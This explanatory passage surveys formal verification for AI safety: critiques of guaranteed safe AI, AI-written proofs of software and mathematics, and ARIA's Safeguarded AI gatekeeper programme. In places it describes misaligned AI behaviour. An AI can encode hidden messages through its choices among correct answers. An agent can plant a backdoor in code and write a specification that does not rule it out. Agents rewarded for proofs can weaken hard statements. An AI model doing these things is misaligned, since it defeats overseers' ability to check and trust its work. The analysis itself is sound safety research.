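| Make only approved sequences | Whether the order is on a list | The machine and possible attacks on it |
| Never make known pathogens | Whether the order encodes a listed pathogen or a working variant | The machine, attacks, and the effects of changes to a sequence |
| Make only harmless sequences | Whether the product could hurt anyone | The machine, attacks, human biology and the ways people might use the product |

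Suppose a biosafety board signs a list of approved sequences. To guarantee the first rule, someone has to prove three things:

- **Software.** For every possible input, the program starts the pumps only if the order is on the list and the board's signature is valid.
- **Hardware.** The processor runs this program and no other, and nothing else can start the pumps.
- **Tampering.** If anyone opens the machine to bypass the processor, sensors detect it and erase the cryptographic keys that the machine needs to operate.

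The software proof is realistic, since engineers have verified an entire operating system kernel. The other two are much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems. They cite an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip, where a rare instruction charges it until it opens a backdoor.

Errors in chemical synthesis also complicate the rule. If a machine makes a mistake in one step out of 200, only 37% of its 200-letter strands will be correct. The others may not be on the list, so the machine would constantly break the rule as written. The rule would have to limit what the machine tries to make, and someone would have to bound the danger of accidental products separately. A buyer could also join several approved pieces into a sequence that nobody approved.

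The second rule requires more than a list of forbidden DNA sequences, because many sequences can encode the same protein. If each of a protein's 300 building blocks could be encoded in three ways, about 10¹⁴³ sequences would produce that protein. The machine could compare proteins instead, but it would still have to recognise altered proteins that work just as well.

The third rule has drawn the most criticism. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has replied that he had an approved list in mind and never proposed that a machine should work out which sequences are safe. That answers the objection only for the first rule. The critics had reason to read the proposal as more ambitious, because the 2023 paper refers to designs that are "provably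 safe for humans". With an approved list, the board judges which sequences are safe, and the proof can't correct the board's mistakes.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Nora Ammann, another contributor to the framework paper, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Many of the objections it addresses come from an essay by Andrew Dickson, who argues that biology and society have no complete formal model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple bacterium. Dickson says that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating whole human bodies for years.

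Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need precise predictions. It can rely on an over-approximation, a model that allows everything that could really happen and possibly more. Such a model might establish only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, but that can be enough. Neural network verifiers also over-approximate when they replace exact values with ranges.

Over-approximation can make a system too cautious to be useful. If a car's model allows a nearby pedestrian to move at up to 10 metres per second, about as fast as a sprinter, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 20 metres after two seconds. The model is sound for nearly everyone, but a car that relied on it could hardly drive through a city. With a limit of 2 metres per second, the car could drive normally, but the model would be wrong whenever someone ran.

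For viruses, Ammann suggests checking every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect people. This check requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies.

The check is sound only if it covers every way a virus can enter a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that included only proteins could wrongly classify them as safe. A sequence can also do harm without infecting anyone, for example by encoding a toxin. Ammann presents the idea as an illustration, not a finished design.

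Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and useful, and wants to see a demonstration. This is a factual question, and the answer probably differs between fields. Engineers have such models for simplified traffic, but nobody has one for the human body. Ammann thinks the framework best suits well-understood fields, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots.

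Dickson also objects that even a perfect model needs data about the starting situation. In 2024 researchers published a 1.4-petabyte map of about a millionth of a human brain. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

Ammann answers that ranges are enough here too, which is true if the uncertainty stays small. A thermostat brings a room to nearly the same temperature however warm or cold it was at the start, but in a chaotic system, an uncertainty that doubles every day grows about a thousandfold in ten days. Ammann accepts this limit and excludes fields dominated by chaos.

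Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any AI system able to carry out a complicated, catastrophic plan must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such a system needs to predict the course of only one plan and can correct mistakes as it goes, whereas a guarantee has to cover every action the verifier might approve. The system's knowledge might also exist only in an opaque neural network that nobody could check.

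*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that existing theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can forbid the system from leaving those conditions. This is convincing for circuits and motors, but the gaps in our knowledge of biology are a much bigger problem.

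Hatfield-Dodds objects to the framework as a whole because it only replaces the problem of showing directly that the AI system is safe with the problem of showing that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers examined specific threats and asked why each one would or wouldn't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Developers could also reuse the same formal model for many AI systems.

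Moving the problem to the model helps when the model is easier to check than the AI system. The equations for a braking car, for example, are simpler than the network that drives it. But Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest allowing for a range of possible human reactions, but a model that permits almost any reaction to a message can hardly be used to show that any message is safe.

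### How much would a bound be worth?

Dickson accuses the framework's advocates of promising a zero failure rate, and adds that it would be far less useful to estimate that a DNA synthesiser will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a verifier can prove that the probability of failure is below some small number without proving it is zero.

Ammann is right about the mathematics, but the bound is only as reliable as the model:

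P(harm) ≤ P(the model is wrong) + P(harm according to the model).

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the model used in the proof omits something important. Even if a verifier proves that the risk within the model is at most one in a billion, the bound on the total risk is still slightly more than one in a thousand. For catastrophic risks, uncertainty about the model can therefore matter more than the proof.

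Omohundro points out that engineers have always worked with simplified models. Chip designers follow design rules that make their products reliable even though nobody simulates every atom. A builder may design a beam for 20 tonnes when the expected load is 10.

Such margins work well against accidents, partly because engineers have learned from earlier failures how large the margins need to be. They are less reassuring against an intelligent adversary such as a hostile AI system, which, unlike wind on a bridge, might look for the weakest point. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise insist that designs must withstand deliberate attack.

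Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann answers that, as with the shield for a car, the verifier only has to prove that a backup controller could still restore safety after the next few steps. This works for a car that can stop, but not for a released virus or a published secret, which no backup controller can take back.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Anyone can check a mathematical proof, but Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that its circuits match those in the proof. Users of an online chatbot are even less likely to find out which system is answering them. This challenges the claim by Dalrymple and colleagues that parties could verify a guarantee with minimal trust in one another, a process they compare to verifying nuclear treaties.

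Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular device, but acknowledges that people must also be able to trust the hardware. A device with the right key can produce a valid signature even if someone has rewired its pumps. Someone therefore still has to inspect the machine, as inspectors have done under nuclear treaties, or supervise its manufacture and protect it afterwards.

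Dickson's objection therefore largely holds, although it makes guarantees harder to obtain rather than impossible. How reliable tamper detection can become is an engineering question that attacks on prototypes could help answer.

### Who can write the specification?

The review of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal suggests that an early rule might require AI systems to refuse to help terrorists spread harmful viruses. A commenter on the review replies that nobody knows how to define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" in terms of a program's inputs and outputs. Level 4 of the framework allows a specification to leave such concepts to a trained neural network, but the guarantee would then depend on that network being right.

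Proving that a system follows a rule also doesn't make the rule a good one. Another commenter notes that someone could use the same tools to prove that a plane will fly into any building its operator chooses.

Omohundro answers that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. For example, programs must not leak private information, and robots must not crash into things. American health authorities already have detailed rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and a first step would be to put these in a form a computer can check. Omohundro agrees that choosing the right rules is difficult and thinks it should be one of humanity's main tasks for the next decade.

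Both sides therefore accept that some narrow rules are feasible, but they disagree about whether such rules would block the most dangerous routes to catastrophe. The rules could do so if causing the catastrophe requires a machine with a few well-defined functions, such as a DNA synthesiser. They would offer much less protection against an AI system that persuades people to act on its behalf.

Ammann intends the framework for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. Critics asked how anyone could specify that an AI system must not exploit people's psychology, or build a sound model of the human mind. Ammann has no such specification and instead proposes restricting what the system can communicate.

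If a task has only one correct answer, the verifier can require a proof that the system's answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, choosing among them can convey ten bits, and over many tasks the system could use these choices to send a hidden message.

Few useful tasks have a single correct answer. A list of different numbers has only one sorted order, but infinitely many programs can sort it. Developers could ask for the shortest such program and use alphabetical order to break ties, but proving that no shorter program works is usually very hard. Ammann therefore also suggests limiting the AI system's choice among correct answers instead of eliminating it.

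The restriction would exclude ordinary conversation and most advice. One critic asked what share of economically valuable work would remain, but neither Ammann nor the framework paper gives an estimate. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep its advantage over explicit software on many tasks, and the risks of using machine learning for those tasks would need a different solution.

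## Do AI systems that write proofs change what can be guaranteed?

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on AI systems to write proofs, because people write them very slowly. The usual example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that its 8,700 lines of C required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. According to the Dafny project (2025), which develops a language for verified programs, the proofs for the C compiler CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler. For decades, the work required was a strong argument against formal verification outside a few critical systems.

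Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argued that language models would remove the labor of writing proofs. A model can invent a false step, but the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so these errors slow the work without making the proof unsound. Earlier, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were writing proofs millions of lines long with little help.

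### From tests to proofs

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project as evidence that verification no longer requires years of expert effort.

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on generated inputs to find crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 of these entry points, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmers wrote into the code).

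This has the same form as a specification for a neural network, ∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)), but the number of possible inputs in X has more than 150 million digits. A proof can still cover them all, because programs usually contain a reason why they work. Suppose a program reserves 100 bytes of memory, reads a length from the input and copies that many bytes. If it first rejects every length above 100, the proof needs only two cases, one where the copy fits and one where no copy happens. Without the check, the proof fails at the copy step, and a length of 101 is a counterexample.

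Claude wrote the proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, whose small core program checked each one. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A compiled program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The project took a few weeks. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in libexpat that caused writes past the end of a block of memory on certain inputs. If a library needed a fix, the proof can apply only to the fixed version.

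The proofs apply to a simplified machine with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. It runs one self-contained program with a single thread. OpenNET lists several risks outside the model, including threads that interfere with one another, libraries loaded at run time, and hardware that malfunctions. The property also doesn't require correct results, so an image library that turned every picture black would satisfy it.

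Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression format zlib follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. That description could be wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the other 850 or so were edge cases the team already knew about.

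Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a first step towards closing this gap. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 started in mid-September and published a proof about a complete x86 program six weeks later. Even a trivial program is complicated on x86. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and four jumps in the RISC-V version, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the x86 version that Zellic had to analyse.

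Zellic's theorem covers every run of the program from the moment Linux starts it. The theorem allows a crash before the programmer's own code is reached, but every run that reaches that code ends in a specified way. The theorem assumes that the program runs on a particular processor model and that every request for memory succeeds. A user with another processor would need a new proof or a more general one.

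Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified the code that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption on ARM processors. They proved much more than that the program doesn't crash. For example, they proved forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

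### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Mathematics is a purer test of proof writing because it involves no processor or operating system. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, after a year spent repairing a gap that a reviewer had found in an earlier version. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a community effort to formalize the proof in the proof assistant Lean, and people expected the work to take years.

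Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days in 2026. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and took about six billion tokens of model output to produce. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded with a platform that kept a graph of all the theorem statements, so that each agent could see what to prove next. Humans contributed to the mathematics only by occasionally giving instructions about priorities.

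People can trust the result without reading all 13 million lines, but someone must check that the final statement means what it should. If a file defined powers so that aⁿ was always 1, the left side of Fermat's equation would be 2 and the right side 1, and a "proof" would take one line. Anthropic therefore used a program that compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement of it, and confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard agrees that it proves the theorem.

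Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 AI-written proof files that OpenAI had checked by machine did not state the theorem their paper claimed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines, and six checkers accepted it although nobody can explain why it works. A guarantee requires someone to understand the statement being proved, even if nobody understands the proof.

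### Is the specification the new bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part of verification is now choosing what to prove, because proofs have become easy to produce. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they support it with evidence. When a language model translates a program into a formal model and then proves something about the formal model, two errors can pass every check.

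A formal description of a program may not match the program. In one test, an AI system described how servers running the ZooKeeper software vote for a leader. The real code replaces a server's old vote when a new one arrives, but the AI system's version kept both. Frontier models that wrote such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the actual code. A proof about an inaccurate description might be correct but not guarantee how the actual program behaves.

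The specification may also fail to express what people want. Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers asking an AI system to formalise the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false claim becomes provable. In another study, Lean accepted 89.5% of the graduate-level statements an agent produced, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Language models that judged AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the failures. Rewarding an agent for finished proofs also gives it an incentive to weaken difficult statements.

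Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that the volume of proofs undermines the old safeguards. When a proof took years, reviewers examined its specification closely and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by about 1,000, and nobody can review all of their specifications as carefully. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software verified. He also notes that proofs about compiled code still depend on models of the processor and Linux.

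Such gaps have already caused trouble. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen replied that proofs eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. It also revised its documentation to state the limits more clearly. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar case, in which random testing of a verified zlib program uncovered a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The proof had assumed that this software was correct.

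Defenders of AI-written proofs reply that reviewing a specification takes far less work than reviewing the code or the proof. The cryptographic library *libshrincs* (2026), whose proofs came mostly from language models, has a tutorial to help people who have never used Rocq check its definitions and assumptions. Leip argues that the checker and the processor model take effort only once, because every later proof can reuse them. The Signal project had 250 lines of proof for every trusted line. But the 26,000 trusted lines are still a lot to read, and an error in any of them could matter.

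The successful projects also had good specifications before the AI systems started. The OSS-Fuzz tests already defined a crash, zlib had a published standard, cryptographers had spent years defining forward secrecy, and Mathlib contained the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. These projects show that AI systems can prove demanding statements that are already well specified. They are weaker evidence about ordinary software, most of which has no specification (Galois, *Specifications Don't Exist*). Keles doubts that some layers of software can ever have one. No formula defines a good user interface, for example, although a database has clear rules.

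### The software around a model

A language model depends on a lot of conventional software. One program loads the weights and multiplies the matrices, a compiler turns that program into instructions for the GPUs, and other programs control who may read the weights and what an agent may do. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a RAND report on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this infrastructure. The table gives examples of guarantees developers could aim for.

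| Component | Possible guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code and compiler | The GPUs compute the function that the weights define, within a known rounding error | Whether the function gives acceptable answers |
| Access control | Nobody can copy the weights without two people's approval | Whether those two people are honest |
| Sandbox, which isolates an agent's programs | The agent can reach only the listed files and websites | Harm that it does through permitted websites |

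These targets are realistic because people can state them precisely, but the October proofs do not cover them yet. They apply only to single-threaded programs, while a large model runs on thousands of threads at once, often across several machines.

Cryptography can answer part of Dickson's question about how anyone could know that the system in a proof is the one they are using. A chatbot's provider might, for instance, have switched to a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system in which a provider first commits to a model, in effect by publishing a fingerprint of its weights. The provider can then attach a short proof to each reply showing that those weights produced it. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) gives the system's speed as 110 tokens a second on one GPU, for a model with 400 billion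 parameters. The proof establishes only which model replied, so a harmful reply would come with an equally valid proof.

Proofs that are easy to produce can also make the code that models write safer to use. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes much of the new interest in verification to AI agents that write programs nobody fully understands. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code. As with proof-carrying code, the AI system doesn't have to be trustworthy as long as someone else controls the specification. An agent that writes the code, the specification and the proof could put a backdoor in the code and write a specification that doesn't rule it out.

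Neural network verifiers are themselves programs, so an AI system could also try to prove that one of them is sound. The proof would have to cover rounding, which caused even the formally verified certifier in Murray's experiments to give wrong results.

### Why weights are harder than code

A neural network runs on a short program whose few loops multiply matrices in the same way regardless of the numbers in them, so a single proof that the loops never crash covers every network of that design. A proof about the network's answers has to use those numbers, which are the network's parameters. Claude's proof needed 33 lines for each instruction. If a proof about Llama-3.3-70B needed 33 lines for each of its 70 billion parameters, it would have about 2.3 trillion lines, roughly 13,000 times as many as the whole October project.

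Even that estimate may be far too low, because it assumes the proof grows only in proportion to the network. The program that copies bytes is safe on every input because of one comparison. Nobody designs a trained network's weights to provide such a reason, and the effect of each neuron depends on thousands of others.

A true property of a network may have no short proof, even though a counterexample to a false one is always easy to check. The translation that makes verification NP-complete turns any logical formula into a question about a network. If every true property of every network had a short proof, there would also be a short proof that any unsolvable formula has no solution, which most complexity theorists believe is false. A better AI system can find a proof that people have missed, but it can't make the shortest proof any shorter.

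This argument concerns the hardest networks, and trained ones may be easier. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on Anthropic's October project, had earlier helped write the compact proofs about small transformers. AI agents could do much of the work of explaining a network and designing a matching proof, and they could try thousands of explanations. But if the noise in the weights has no structure, more work will not help.

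Making proofs easier to write also does not supply a definition of "harmless" for a chatbot, or a world model for a general AI system. It helps more where people already have a definition of safety and a model of the world. For example, VerSAILLE needs safety proofs about control envelopes. An AI system could write these proofs for many more machines, and perhaps with more realistic assumptions than a car in front that never changes its speed.

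In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that, given the progress in AI, engineers should design systems from the start so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify whatever they have already built. Faster proof writing strengthens this argument for the parts of a system that conventional programs can handle, since verifying such a program now takes weeks instead of years. It helps much less with the parts that still need a large neural network.

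## Should work on guarantees be scaled up?

A government or foundation that wants safer AI can pay for proofs, tests, monitoring or other work. Cheaper proof writing makes guarantees more attractive, but changes which parts of the work still need public money. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has already had to make this choice, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI and dropped much of the original plan within about two years.

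### The plan for a gatekeeper

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the framework paper on guaranteed safe AI. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) proposed using advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. The gatekeeper would combine world models with proofs. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation, and argued that such research had received little funding because people considered it impossible or impractical.

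The programme had three tracks. One would develop languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs, one would develop the machine learning, and one would apply the results. ARIA planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant for the machine learning track, with applications due by 1 October 2025.

The plan also had a political aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann recalls that ARIA wanted to use successful demonstrations to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

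### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA stopped the machine-learning track shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. General models would probably soon acquire many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the grant. ARIA moved the money to the proof tools.

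ARIA then changed the applications track, which had aimed to show that AI could run physical systems with guarantees, as a much safer alternative to offering a general-purpose chatbot. The agency says on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It cancelled the next round of these projects and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

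Under the new thesis, the main product is an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. Ammann points out that today's proof software was designed for people. The new tools would keep programs, specifications and proofs in a shared store that can block any change that lacks a valid proof. Many agents could work on copies of the store at once, while other tools would show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification.

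ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, invited teams to build verified security software in eight-week cycles. ARIA planned to fund three to six such teams and one team of attackers. By the autumn, it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further round offered £2.5–3.5 million per team, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme ends in late 2027.

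ARIA cancelled the track that would have developed the general gatekeeper, so its change of course isn't evidence that a gatekeeper would fail. The change does show that the plan depended on two forecasts, one of which was that the necessary machine learning would need a dedicated team. Claude's software proofs suggest that, for proof writing, Dalrymple was right to abandon this forecast, but they don't show that general-purpose models can build trustworthy world models.

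The other forecast was that the most dangerous AI might not become widely available. The failure of this forecast is more damaging, because a gatekeeper restrains only the systems whose owners choose to use it. Ammann now thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely.

ARIA's new targets also avoid the hardest objections to the original plan, since specifying a network protocol doesn't require a model of human biology or society. But ARIA gives speed and urgency as its reasons for the change, and says it still believes in the original vision. The thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications.

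### What proofs offer that tests don't

The strongest reason to fund proofs is that tests can't cover every input a capable attacker might choose, and the attacker needs only one flaw that the tests missed. ARIA argues that a proof can reverse the attacker's advantage, because if a program provably stays within its specification on every input, there is no unintended behaviour to exploit.

Ammann adds in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that bug-finding AI models help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders must also install the repairs, which can take a long time in a power grid or water plant that has to keep running. Ammann's main precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. It produced verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

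This argument covers only attacks that work by sending data to a program. It leaves out attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers' products or measure a chip's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover cause 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost. ARIA replies that defenders could then concentrate on the remaining attacks. The argument is also much weaker for chatbots, because nobody has managed to specify what it means for one to be safe.

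Another advantage is that people can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. A regulator could accept a company's proof, or one company could build on another's verified software. Ammann suggests that cryptography could let a company prove a property of its product without revealing how the product works. Checkable proofs could also matter between states, since a government is unlikely to take a rival's word that its AI systems obey agreed limits.

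But as Ammann acknowledges, the other party still has to know that the proof describes the system in use. Checking this is easier for published software than for computers in a rival's data centre, so companies are closer to benefiting than states are.

Partial results can also be useful. One of ARIA's examples is SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote servers. A team could first verify the code that reads incoming messages and checks who is logging in, then the code that manages several connections at once, and finally a complete server program. The first stage would help on its own, because that code handles data from strangers, and a single bug in it can give attackers control of millions of machines.

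How much verification helps depends on what remains unverified. ARIA expects attackers to find it increasingly easy to target the layers beneath an application, such as the compiler and the processor. If those layers are full of flaws, verifying a login procedure may only lead attackers to exploit those flaws instead.

AI models can now write many proofs, which makes some work on guarantees more worth funding and the rest less so. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which off-the-shelf models produced verified programs in 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny and 27% of those in Lean. Public money for a specialised proof-writing model will achieve little if general models keep improving at this, which is why ARIA stopped its machine-learning track. Funding for specifications, processor models and tools for reviewing them is more useful than before, because each can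 now support far more proofs.

Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use the open-source toolkit to train their models. A model can learn to write programs that pass a set of tests but fail in other cases, whereas a proof checker accepts a program only if it is proved correct in every case.

### Will the methods arrive in time?

A guarantee that takes ten years to develop won't help with a system that arrives in two. ARIA's leaders partly accept this objection. Dalrymple says the programme must have an impact sooner because AI is progressing faster, and he prefers information technology partly because its results come quickly. Anthropic's interpretability team has likewise moved towards work that could be useful within 18 months.

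The best reply to the timing objection is that progress in AI also speeds up work on guarantees. It speeds up writing and checking proofs, where the AI system can get immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded. It helps much less with measuring how a new molecule affects human cells, or getting regulators to agree on a definition of harm. Even finished software takes time to reach the organisations that need it. The objection is therefore strongest against the original gatekeeper and weakest against proofs about existing software.

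Relying on AI agents creates a further risk, because a proof checker doesn't catch weak specifications. Ammann's open questions include whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, people may lose much of the AI help that was expected to make the methods available sooner.

### Would restricted systems lose the race?

Suppose two companies offer AI systems that manage factories. One system acts immediately, while the other waits for a verifier, which rejects a tenth of its useful actions because it can't prove them safe. Unless customers or the law require the proof, the unrestricted system will probably win. A safety method protects few people if most developers decline to use it, even if it works perfectly. ARIA's experience supports this objection. The agency changed its applications track after concluding that it could not count on developers to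 withhold high-risk AI.

The first of two answers in Ammann's revised plan is to choose components that help whoever installs them, regardless of what anyone else does. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for communications that once ran over dedicated wires. Such a firewall would make a water company safer even if every AI developer ignored the programme.

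The other answer is that guarantees can open new markets for AI. Some organisations can't responsibly let AI make decisions without a guarantee, so they must choose between a restricted system and no AI system. Ammann mentions grid balancing, supply chains and the design of clinical trials, and expects benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. This is plausible for regulated industries, but much less so for general-purpose assistants, which more than a billion people already use without a guarantee.

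### False confidence

Keles' complaint about the label "verified software" is also an argument about funding, because a narrow proof can do harm if people treat it as a broad one. Suppose a proof eliminates 40% of a company's risk from cyberattacks. If the company's managers then neglect other precautions and the remaining risk doubles, the total risk rises to 120% of its original level.

ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that a proof's assumptions may fail in practice. It has therefore budgeted £2–3 million to pay independent attackers, who can watch each team's work for six weeks and then have one week to break the result. The builders spend the eighth week studying the attackers' report and choosing their next target. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, and rejects proposals with vague or inflated claims.

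The attackers' work is a form of testing, so it can miss flaws. But it complements the proof by examining the assumptions the proof relies on. It's too early to judge how well this works, because ARIA scheduled the first cycle to begin in September 2026. Even if it works well, a later customer could still misunderstand what the proof covers.

### What else could the money buy?

Even useful research may not be worth scaling up if the same people could do more good elsewhere. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to compare 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 took part, each rating only areas within their expertise.

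The specialists gave two ratings from 1 to 5. One was for importance, meaning whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or causes over $10 billion in damage. The other was for tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the 76 areas with enough answers. A selection shows where guarantees stood:

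| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Analysing a network's features and circuits | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 |

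Evaluation and monitoring ranked highest, which supports the argument from opportunity cost. Validating and applying interpretability methods ranked far above formal verification, but the search for circuits ranked below it. The specialists considered formal verification fairly important, and ranked it low mostly because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

These ranks are fragile. Only 11 people rated formal verification, and it would have risen ten places if one of them had changed a tractability rating from 1 to 5. Verifiable architectures, the area that includes guaranteed safe AI, divided the specialists more than any other. Its ratings had a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, compared with about 2 for ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5. Many of the 12 raters must therefore have chosen values near the ends of the scale, so the middling average combines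 strong support with strong scepticism.

The survey also ended in March 2025, before AI systems were writing proofs at today's scale. Its question about formal verification was about AI systems themselves, not the conventional software that ARIA now wants to protect, so the answers are weak evidence about the value of the new programme.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by American scientific advisers, is harsher about neural networks, describing verification as "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. It concludes that existing methods cannot scale to provide meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. It adds that local robustness is often the wrong property to verify, because changes in the weather affect most machines more than tiny changes to pixels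 do.

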